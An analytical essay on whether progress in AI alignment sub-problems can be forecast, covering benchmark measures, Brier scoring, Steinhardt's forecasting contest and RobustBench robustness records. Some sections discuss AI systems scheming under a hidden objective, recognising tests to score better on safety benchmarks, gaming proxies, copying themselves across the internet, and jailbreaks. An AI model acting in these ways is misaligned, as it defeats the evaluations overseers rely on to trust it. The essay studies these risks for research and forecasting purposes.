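# Can Progress on Specific AI Alignment Sub-Problems Be Predicted in Advance?

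## What it means to predict progress on an alignment sub-problem

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers divide it into sub-problems that teams can work on separately. Within each sub-problem they follow research directions, each using one family of methods. Laboratories, governments and charities have to choose which directions get money and staff, usually long before the results are in, so they are making forecasts even if they don't write them down. The question is whether anyone can accurately predict which sub-problems will see progress, with which methods, and by when.

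### Five sub-problems and their measures

The field has no agreed list of sub-problems. Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety sorts about 800 links into dozens of agendas. The five below are among the best known, and some are much easier to measure than others.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. In the classic case, an attacker makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Progress means higher accuracy under attack. For image classifiers, an accepted measure is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies standard attacks, which may alter each picture only up to a fixed limit, and reports the share of pictures a classifier still gets right. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist, noted in the fifth post of the series *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022) that gains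 in accuracy on ordinary inputs do not necessarily bring robustness, and that no model then had human-level robustness even on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. Robustness is harder to measure for chatbots, where attackers use jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Dario Amodei pointed out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that jailbreaks can be found only by trial. A low success rate for attackers may therefore just mean that they tried the wrong attacks.

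Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, in terms people can understand. Most single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use tools such as the sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei heads, found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Features are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour they explain.

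*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Leo Gao of OpenAI, describes two better families of measure. The first tests feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, simulate the feature's activity from that explanation alone, replace the real values with the simulated ones, and check whether the model performs as well as before. The second tests circuit faithfulness, meaning whether a small set of components (a circuit) produces a behaviour as claimed. Researchers replace the activity of all other components with uninformative values and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao reports that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so they use weaker ones. Results from different years are also hard to compare. In 2022 a well-known paper explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more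 than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Experimenters usually pick questions whose answers they know and the judge does not, and measure progress by the rise in the judge's accuracy. That rise depends on the judge, the questions and how much more the AI systems know, and no combination of these has become standard. For debate, *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), falls back on whether an AI trained through human-judged debate would score 100%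 on an existing test of truthfulness. A model might reach that score simply by knowing more.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. In the usual thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the person will believe the diamond is safe, and training the system to give answers the person agrees with will teach it to say the diamond is safe. Researchers can train a secret into a model and score a method on whether it recovers the secret, but this only tests for knowledge they put there themselves. No accepted measure covers the general problem. In the 2023 list, the verdict depended on whether a group of authors judged some proposal more than 90% likely to work.

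The last sub-problem is reducing failures that researchers already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Progress here means a lower failure rate on a test. There are many tests, but they do not all measure the same thing. Arb Research observes that some work on lie detection counts a statement as a lie only if the model intends to deceive, while other work counts any statement the model believes to be false. Hendrycks recorded the complaint that experimenters goad models into lying in contrived situations. A model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

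### Four things a forecaster might predict

The most tractable target is a benchmark score by a given date. One question on the 2023 list asks when adversarial robustness on RobustBench will reach 95%. A sufficiently robust model might exist for months before anyone submitted it, so the drafters chose the date someone builds the model, not the date it enters the leaderboard. In case the leaderboard closed, they named a "resolution council", a panel whose best guess would settle the question. Chess is the standard example of success with this kind of target. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Most other attempts to forecast AI went badly, and *Forecasting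 AI Progress* suggests that vaguer targets may be the reason.

A forecaster can also predict which of two methods will do better in a given experiment, for example whether a sparse autoencoder or a simple classifier will catch more lies on a named test set. The result may come within weeks, but the better method may still not be good enough to rely on.

Whether a research direction will succeed is much less clearly defined, because people disagree about how long to wait and what to count as success. In the discussion under Gao's essay, one commenter proposed that "promising" should mean that a direction could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour added. By that standard, weak results today are hardly evidence against a direction. Funders would like a more precise question, such as this one from the 2023 list: how much does each extra $10 million of interpretability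 research raise the chance that interpretability methods alone will successfully predict misbehaviour in a large AI model by 2040? No event can settle this, because nobody can observe both the world with the extra money and the world without it.

The boldest forecasts give a date by which a sub-problem will be solved. Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Amodei wrote in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. To score these forecasts, someone would first have to define "fully decode" and "reliable".

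All four differ from predicting AI capabilities, the subject of most published AI forecasts. Knowing exactly how capable models will be in 2030 would not be enough to know how well aligned they will be. Hendrycks assessed how far general progress in AI would help with each of a list of safety problems. He expected it to help with moral decision-making, saw little evidence that it makes models more honest, and thought it would probably make them harder to keep from seeking power, since power-seeking works better for a more capable system.

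Predicting progress also differs from predicting which failures will appear. The 2023 list includes the chance that the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet, which is a forecast about a hazard rather than progress on a remedy. A remedy might arrive before the hazard or long after it, or the hazard might never appear, leaving the remedy untested.

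### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that decides whether it came true. The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), one forecast scores (*f* − *o*)². A person's Brier score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

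Squaring the error removes any reason to exaggerate. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *f*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the uncertainty in the event itself, and she cannot reduce it by shading her answer.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the events given an 80% chance should occur. Calibration is valuable but limited. If two of ten questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). Another who says 90% for the two that happen and 10% for the other eight scores 0.01 and is far more useful to a funder. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts, and resolvable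 questions about alignment are scarce. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes five independent forecasts at 80% will see three or fewer come true about a quarter of the time, so that result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and forecasters commonly start from one. In December 2022 the researcher Neel Nanda published a list of 200 concrete open problems in interpretability. A user of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions they write themselves, later opened the market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). The list showed existing work on 12 problems when the market opened in July 2023 and on 29 when it closed at the start of 2025. So 17 of the 188 untouched problems, or 9%, attracted work in a little over 17 months, and 9% would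 be a sensible first guess at the chance that any one of the rest will attract work over a similar period. The comparable cases are much less obvious for the prediction that "interpretability will be solved". One suggestion in the 2023 list is to look at how long it generally takes to develop a "highly ambitious but feasible technology" that a serious field is trying to build. Counting only feasible technologies excludes every project that turned out to be impossible, and whether interpretability is one of those is a large part of what people want to know.

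### Turning "interpretability will be solved by 2030" into a question

One way people have tried to make claims like this resolvable is to wait for consensus. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* resolves when researchers widely agree that they fully understand GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The rule has no deadline and allows no partial answer, even though the question is phrased as a percentage. A commenter noticed this mismatch. Traders had put the market at 33%, which might mean either that the work is a third done or that it has a one in three chance of ever being finished.

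Questions that count something have clearer answers. The market on Nanda's list resolved at 14% after "a bit of coding". But its rule counted a problem as solved if the list showed any existing work on it, so a failed first attempt could count as much as a full solution. A question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published*, is even further from measuring understanding, because a field can publish many papers without solving anything. It covers the ten years to February 2031 and has a median forecast of about 14,400 papers.

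One person's judgement can also settle a forecast. In one Manifold market, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky personally judges whether, by the end of 2026, anyone has found, inside a language model, a pattern of a kind unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. This test comes closer to measuring real insight into what models do, but traders have to predict Yudkowsky's judgement as well as the science.

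An exercise that Amodei describes may be a better starting point. A "red team" at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an alignment flaw, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic's stated goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A resolvable question based on this exercise and goal might read as follows.

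> By 31 December 2030, will a team correctly name the planted flaw in at least 40 of 50 altered copies of a language model, and clear at least 45 of 50 copies that had only harmless retraining? The team sees the copies' internal activity but none of their answers. The original model must have cost more than $10 million to train, in 2023 dollars. An independent group plants the flaws, and three referees named in advance publish the result. If nobody runs the test in time, the answer is no.

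This resolves several ambiguities. It specifies whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year. It defines "interpretability" as the use of a model's internals alone, and the cost threshold, which comes from the 2023 list, rules out toy models. It defines "solved" as reaching two hit rates. The thresholds are arbitrary, though, and a team that found 39 flaws would count as a failure.

The bigger loss is that the question doesn't measure understanding. A classifier trained on internal activity might pass the test even if nobody could explain how the model works. Gao wants understanding because people who know why an alignment method works are better placed to see when it will stop working. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally in training. And under the last sentence of the rule, the answer is "no" if a good enough method exists but nobody pays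 for the test. The RobustBench question avoids that problem because it is about when a suitable model exists, but someone then has to judge what an untested model could do.

The rewritten question can also be easier than the original claim. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that nobody is likely to compress terabytes of model weights into a paragraph of explanation, since a model that simple would not have needed the terabytes. A critic replying to Gao went further, arguing that a person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a complete answer to one narrow question requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns that answer. Someone persuaded by this could consistently put "solved by 2030" near zero and the planted-flaw test at 60%. Asking for more than one forecast would help, for instance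 by adding a question on whether any technique will score above zero on one of Gao's strictest metrics by the same date. The gap between a forecaster's two answers would give some idea of what she means by "solved".

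## Arguments about which sub-problems should be predictable

Once someone has run the planted-flaw test, anyone can look up whether the team passed. Much alignment research never produces a result that clear, and several writers have argued that this makes some parts of the field fundamentally harder to assess than others. Most of them were asking how well people can check alignment research, or how soon AI systems could speed it up, so applying their arguments to forecasting requires a further inference.

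### Three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. He calls research "number-go-up" when people judge it mainly by whether a precise metric improved. His standard example of such a metric is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Research on AI capabilities has many of these metrics, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model flatters its user or cheats on a task to collect its reward. Researchers change the training and check whether these rates fall.

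In physics, biology and the rest of what Carlsmith calls normal science, evaluators ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was a good one, whether a hypothesis fits the other data, and what new predictions it makes. Feedback takes longer and needs interpretation, but rival interpretations often predict different results, which researchers can test with another experiment. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research works this way. He adds that feedback is weaker when researchers have less access to what they study, as when neuroscientists study living brains or economists can't run controlled experiments. By that standard, interpretability is well placed, because researchers can read and change every number inside a model whose weights they have.

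Conceptual research cannot rely on experiments or formal proofs. People reach a view by thinking and arguing, and never find out whether it is right. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreement is common and persistent. In alignment, he includes theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and proposals that nobody can test yet.

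Carlsmith's categories depend on how people can check a result, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. The distinction therefore holds even if all good science involves conceptual thinking, such as noticing that an instrument measures something other than what everyone assumed.

A problem can also move from the conceptual category to the empirical one. Carlsmith classes the 2018 papers that proposed debate and two other scalable oversight methods as conceptual, and notes that more capable models have since made it easier to test their hypotheses. The timing of this change therefore depends partly on progress in AI capabilities.

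Quick, clear feedback should help forecasters because it gives them a series of past values to extend and shows who was right often enough for people to learn from their mistakes. But it isn't sufficient for good forecasts. Mathematicians can check a proof once they have it, which is why Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, yet Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years and nobody could have predicted the date of its proof. His division therefore gives a reason to expect poor forecasts of conceptual work, but it doesn't imply that forecasts of the rest will be good.

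Of the five sub-problems, adversarial robustness and reducing measured failures are mostly number-go-up work. Interpretability and scalable oversight look more like normal science. Work on eliciting latent knowledge is empirical when it tests models with planted secrets, but the general problem is still conceptual.

Carlsmith reports a dispute over how much conceptual alignment research matters. Some people think it is basically the only kind that counts, and others think it is irrelevant. If the first group is right, forecasters can predict only the parts of the field that don't matter much. Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence will require conceptual work that people have to judge before they can test it. He is "cautiously optimistic" that the nearer goal, AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, won't require major advances of that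 kind.

### Ten research areas rated on seven factors

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post that draws on Carlsmith's essay, puts numbers on ideas like these. It considers the order in which AI will speed up progress tenfold in ten areas of AI research. It classes five areas as safety and five as capabilities, and rates each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to a speed-up. The safety areas include AI control, which means getting useful work safely out of AI systems that might be misaligned, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm. These are the ratings for the safety areas.

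| Factor (weight) | Interpretability | Alignment theory | Scalable oversight | AI control | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks (1.0) | 7.62 | 2.12 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 7.62 |
| Engineering more than insight (1.5) | 4.56 | 1.50 | 5.00 | 6.06 | 7.56 |
| Available data (0.2) | 4.88 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 4.12 |
| Clear feedback (2.5) | 3.88 | 1.38 | 3.88 | 4.38 | 3.62 |
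| Little need for computing power (2.5) | 7.88 | 10.00 | 6.75 | 8.12 | 7.62 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI (0.4) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commercial incentive (0.5) | 3.88 | 1.88 | 4.00 | 4.62 | 5.38 |
| Weighted average | 5.53 | 4.04 | 4.76 | 5.78 | 5.93 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Adversarial robustness and eliciting latent knowledge are not among the ten areas.

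The bottom row measures how open each area is to being sped up, not how predictable its progress is. Alignment theory gets more than 70% of its score from needing hardly any computing power. That helps when AI labour becomes cheap, but it doesn't make theorems easier to predict. The feedback row is much closer to what a forecaster needs, and it ranks the areas differently. Dangerous-capability evaluations rank first among the safety areas overall but fourth on feedback. AI control has the highest feedback score of the safety areas, at 4.38, which is still below the lowest score among the capabilities areas, 6.00 for data generation.

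A speed-up could make forecasting harder. If AI makes interpretability research ten times faster starting at some unknown date, a trend fitted to earlier years will be badly wrong after that date. An area can therefore score well in this model even if the timing of its progress is hard to forecast.

The author asks readers to take his conclusions lightly because he spent only about a week on them. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on each area, and averaged his own ratings with those of three AI systems, giving his own more weight. He is unsure of both the ratings and the weights, and says the result is sensitive to the weights. He also left out how far people can divide the work, where human bottlenecks would remain, and whether problems get harder as the easy ones run out. A large advance in AI might speed up everything at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly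 matter. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 5.78 and 5.93 isn't meaningful, but the gap in feedback between safety and capabilities is probably large enough to remain under different ratings and weights. He suggests prediction markets as a better method, but found it hard to write questions with clear enough resolution criteria.

One commenter on the post disputed that capabilities research will keep its advantage in feedback. Once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, the commenter argued, the obvious way to evaluate a new system will also take weeks, so researchers will need quicker proxies. The commenter added that safety researchers already use proxies because they could never run the natural test of an AI's intentions, which is to let the system gain enough power to take over and see whether it does.

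### Predicting a proxy without predicting alignment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, use the absence of that test in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* to criticise the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents. They say that human research contains the same kinds of error, but they expect errors by AI agents to be harder to spot.

The argument starts from the premise that alignment research must eventually deliver an overall safety assessment, which is a probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The assessment has to show low risk and be well calibrated. Nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced system is scheming, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.

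Researchers therefore study proxies. They test models for honesty, train small models to misbehave to study the misbehaviour, and look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much we can learn about the real system from each result. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

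The assessment also has to combine many results whose errors are correlated. Studies share assumptions and methods, and human reviewers share biases. AI researchers that are copies of one model also share weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a system is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes the risk look small. But if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, the risk may be much higher.

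Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose scheming starts at 50%, and each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. Ten reassuring papers then favour "not scheming" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case a paper is 80% likely to reassure whether or not the system is scheming. The odds become

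0.8¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 9.9,

and the probability of scheming is about 9%. More papers of the same kind would barely help. However many reassuring results come in, the probability never falls below 0.1/1.1, which is also about 9%.

Most sciences can tolerate errors like this because later work exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. But an over-optimistic assessment of an advanced AI might come to light only after the system is in use, and by then the damage could be catastrophic, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

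Progress on a proxy may therefore be predictable even when progress on alignment is not. A forecaster who wants the probability that a future system is honest could start with the probability that it passes an honesty test by a certain date. A long record of test scores can help her estimate this. She would then need the probability that a system that passes is also honest outside the test. To estimate that, she needs past cases in which people knew both the system's score and whether it was honest, and there are no such cases for advanced systems. She could be perfectly calibrated on fifty questions about test scores and still have learned nothing about the second probability.

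There is evidence that a proxy can improve while the property it stands for does not. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which harder optimisation against a proxy first raised performance on the true standard and then lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. He also cites Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. Those models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model's awareness of testing can inflate its score.

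One reply comes from *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), which argues that future advances in capabilities will resemble past ones and will "not completely break the existing alignment techniques". If so, a technique's success on today's models is good evidence that it will work on tomorrow's, and researchers can gradually learn how the proxy relates to the property. The weakness of this reply is that it extrapolates from systems whose failures people can usually see. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive, but they doubt that this will hold once models exceed human level.

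So the two sides disagree less about the next model than about much later ones. Bowkis and colleagues themselves describe a series of AI systems, each helping to assess its successor. Forecasters will get some feedback on how well proxies work if early mistakes in that series are small and visible, but not if the first serious mistake comes from a system that can hide it.

### A field without a paradigm

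A more general doubt is that alignment research arguably has no paradigm, meaning a set of methods, measures and exemplary results that researchers in a mature science take for granted. Without one, there is no trend to extrapolate. Russell and Norvig could extrapolate chess ratings because everyone had measured the same thing for decades. Alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work is good, so Carlsmith wonders who would decide what counts as research at the level of top human experts. If the decisive idea belongs to an approach that nobody has thought of yet, current trends contain no information about it.

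But predicting a trend requires an agreed measure more than an agreed method. Any chess program can be rated, however it chooses its moves, and RobustBench accepts any defence that keeps a classifier accurate under attack. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each sub-problem. It is weak for adversarial robustness in image classifiers, where the measure has stayed the same while the methods changed. It is stronger for interpretability, where researchers have changed their minds about what to measure, and strongest for the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

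A new paradigm could also upset forecasts of AI capabilities. A commenter on the seven-factor post pointed out that its capabilities ratings fit today's language models and leave out advances on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind those models. The author agreed that his forecast becomes "significantly less relevant" if general AI comes from a different approach. People still make useful forecasts of capabilities a year or two ahead. The lack of a paradigm is a good reason to distrust a predicted date for "solving" interpretability, but not a forecast of next year's score on a fixed test.

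### If AI could arrive suddenly, could safety breakthroughs?

People who warn that powerful AI may come sooner than expected often cite the history of invention. Wilbur Wright thought heavier-than-air flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the machine that achieved it. Researchers who don't yet know how to solve a problem feel much the same whether the solution is one year off or forty. But if that is a reason not to rule out sudden progress in AI capabilities, the same goes for a sudden breakthrough in safety. Alignment researchers' sense that they are stuck would then be weak evidence of how close they are to a solution.

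Uncertainty about capabilities is wide. The seven-factor post reports an exercise by the evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI will triple the speed of AI research by 2029. Experts in the field put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, put it at 8%.

The argument works against overconfidence, whether someone is certain that a sub-problem will be solved this decade or certain that it won't. It doesn't show that the two kinds of breakthrough are equally likely, because someone can be unsure about two events and still think one far more probable than the other. The Wright story is also a selected example, since people remember the inventor who wrongly predicted that flight was fifty years away and forget the many who correctly thought their goal was decades away.

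The comparison with flight also fails when it comes to scoring forecasts. Everyone at Kitty Hawk could see that the machine flew, but if Bowkis and colleagues are right, an alignment method for very advanced AI could appear to work when it doesn't. A forecaster could then correctly predict that a breakthrough would be announced and still be wrong about whether one had happened.

The two uncertainties are linked as well as similar. More capable models let researchers test ideas about oversight that they could previously only discuss, and may eventually do some of the research. An unexpectedly early advance in capabilities could therefore produce safety results sooner, but also leave less time before people need them. This suggests tying forecasts to AI capabilities instead of dates. A forecast of "within a year of the first model that can do a week's work unaided" may be easier to get right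 than "by 2029". The seven-factor model also avoids dates because it forecasts only an order.

### Can impossibility proofs predict failure?

If a goal is impossible, it is easy to predict that no one will reach it. Großmann seems to offer this kind of forecast for alignment as a whole. His paper claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that it is not solvable even when someone specifies a target, and that solving it would not be enough to protect society. The claim about solvability bears most directly on prediction.

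Großmann collects results by others and proves no theorem of his own. Among those he cites, Agarwal (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every system in a class powerful enough to run any program, whether the system satisfies a given non-trivial alignment property on all inputs. For simpler networks the problem is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) prove a similar limit on deciding, while a system runs, whether an action will cause harm. Ball and colleagues (2026) construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

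Großmann says that all of these concern the worst case. They rule out a general procedure that certifies every system under all conditions, but he accepts that they "do not imply that every restricted system" is hard to verify, and that researchers may solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. The claim he defends in the text, that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, is therefore much weaker than his title.

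Alan Turing proved a similar limit in 1936, when he showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers still prove that particular programs stop, partly by writing them in ways that make the proof easy. AI developers might likewise build systems that are easier to verify, though the cited theorems don't establish how far that can go. Großmann discusses one such proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. He objects that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the world model, which is a serious practical problem but doesn't prove that the approach is impossible.

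He supports the rest of his case with arguments and examples. He responds to the suggestion that approximate alignment may be good enough by arguing that rare failures add up. The arithmetic is right, since if each use has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on what a failure does, which no theorem determines. He also argues that aligned systems can form harmful groups and cites several experiments with interacting AI agents, though he concedes that none of them shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start.

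So the impossibility results justify near-certainty about one forecast, that no universal test of alignment will appear. They are almost no help in predicting whether a classifier will reach 95% on RobustBench or whether a team will find 40 of 50 planted flaws. They are most relevant to jailbreaks. Großmann cites Wolf and colleagues (2023), who show within their own theoretical framework that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has some probability of producing. That is a reason to doubt that chatbots will ever resist every attack, but it doesn't establish how long or expensive a successful attack will have to be.

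### What to look for in the evidence

Forecasting records, experiments and past announcements could support or contradict these arguments. If the arguments are right:

- Forecasters should improve on a simple base rate by more when they predict benchmark scores than when they predict the verdict of a panel. Raw Brier scores won't settle this, because some questions are more uncertain than others to begin with.
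- People who know the field should do better than chance at picking which of two methods will win a specified experiment. They should agree less, and be right less often, about which research direction will turn out to matter.
- Scores should change more smoothly on a familiar test than across different tests of the same property. If deception rates fall for two years on one test and jump back up whenever somebody writes a new one, the trend was mostly about the test.
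- Misses should come in clusters. Forecasts that depend on the same technique, such as the sparse autoencoder, should tend to fail together, so ten of them are worth much less than ten independent forecasts.
- Organisations should meet numerical targets more often than promises to "solve" a sub-problem. Part of any difference will come from organisations choosing numbers they already expect to reach.
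- Forecasts tied to a level of AI capability should be more accurate than forecasts tied to a date, at least for scalable oversight, where researchers often have to wait for better models before they can test anything.
- Attackers should keep finding some way to jailbreak every general-purpose chatbot. The time and money they need could still rise along a predictable curve, and a forecaster could do well by predicting that cost.

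## Forecasting contests and prediction platforms

To test these expectations, researchers need forecasts that were recorded in advance and later scored. For alignment, the clearest case is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began in August 2021. One of its four benchmarks measured adversarial robustness.

### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each benchmark by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether each result fell within the range they thought likely. Each benchmark had a total prize pool of $5,000 across the four years, or about $20 per forecaster per question.

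MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The robustness benchmark was RobustBench's measure for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. These were the forecasts and results for June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) |
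|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. When the contest opened, the best score on RobustBench was 66.56%, from a March 2021 paper. Forecasters expected a gain of 3.8 points over the following year, but no paper from that year beat the record. Measured from the previous record, 65.87% in October 2020, the gain was 0.7 points out of an expected 4.5, or about a sixth.

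Steinhardt found the contrast somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving quickly and safety properties slowly. But the robustness forecast was not especially bad, since the result fell within the forecasters' 90% range, unlike the MATH and MMLU results. A well-calibrated forecaster's central estimates should be too high half the time, so one overestimate is little evidence that forecasters are generally too optimistic about safety.

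A forecast's error can also depend on the exact day the question closes. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a model whose developers released the result on closing day. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) puts the previous record at about 7%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The robustness result depended on how carefully people had attacked the models. RobustBench normally uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One classifier, from a late 2021 conference paper, kept 71.28% accuracy against AutoAttack. But pictures altered to fool the model it was built from lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, and RobustBench flagged the AutoAttack figure as potentially unreliable. A contest that accepted the AutoAttack figure would have concluded that forecasters slightly underestimated progress.

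*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) explains how such errors arise. Most strong attacks calculate which small change to the picture would most increase the classifier's error, make that change, and repeat. If the classifier's output jumps abruptly or its design hides this information, the attack fails even though harmful changes exist. Wang's own defence has this problem, so he also attacks several substitute models and counts the worst result. Robustness has one of the best measures in alignment, but forecasters still have to allow for the chance that a better attack will lower a record score.

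### The robustness record after 2022

Steinhardt checked the MATH and MMLU forecasts again in June 2023, when the best results were 69.6% and 86.4%. The MATH score had already passed the 52% that the original forecasters expected for 2025. Both results fell comfortably within the ranges he had predicted the previous summer. He ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd highest, followed in order by AI experts from a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. The tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so he judged its entrants partly against Metaculus's newer forecasts instead of actual results. Still, the exercise suggests that people who know the field can forecast benchmarks reasonably well when they write down numbers and have some incentive to be right.

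He did not report a robustness result for 2023, so the later results have to come from RobustBench and the papers it draws on. In those sources, the record was about 71% in mid-2023, about 75% in mid-2025, and somewhere in between in mid-2024. The field therefore reached the level forecast for June 2022 roughly a year late.

The current record appears to be 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the 98 robust models that RobustBench lists for this test and gives this figure for a classifier called MeanSparse. Wang instead names a model by Bartoldson and colleagues as the leader. Both models use the same network design, and MeanSparse's score is the highest on record, so it is the safer figure to use. None of the 98 models is newer than 2024, which might mean that progress has stopped, or only that fewer researchers are submitting models.

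The causes of the improvement would have been hard to foresee from the leaderboard alone. Robust classifiers learn from pictures altered by an attacker, and they need far more than the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Better image generators supplied them. The 2023 record of 70.69% came from a classifier trained with 50 million additional synthetic images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) later raised accuracy under attack to 74.97% with a different network design. The new design alone gained only 0.24 points over the previous best. A larger version and five times as much training added another 3.66 points.

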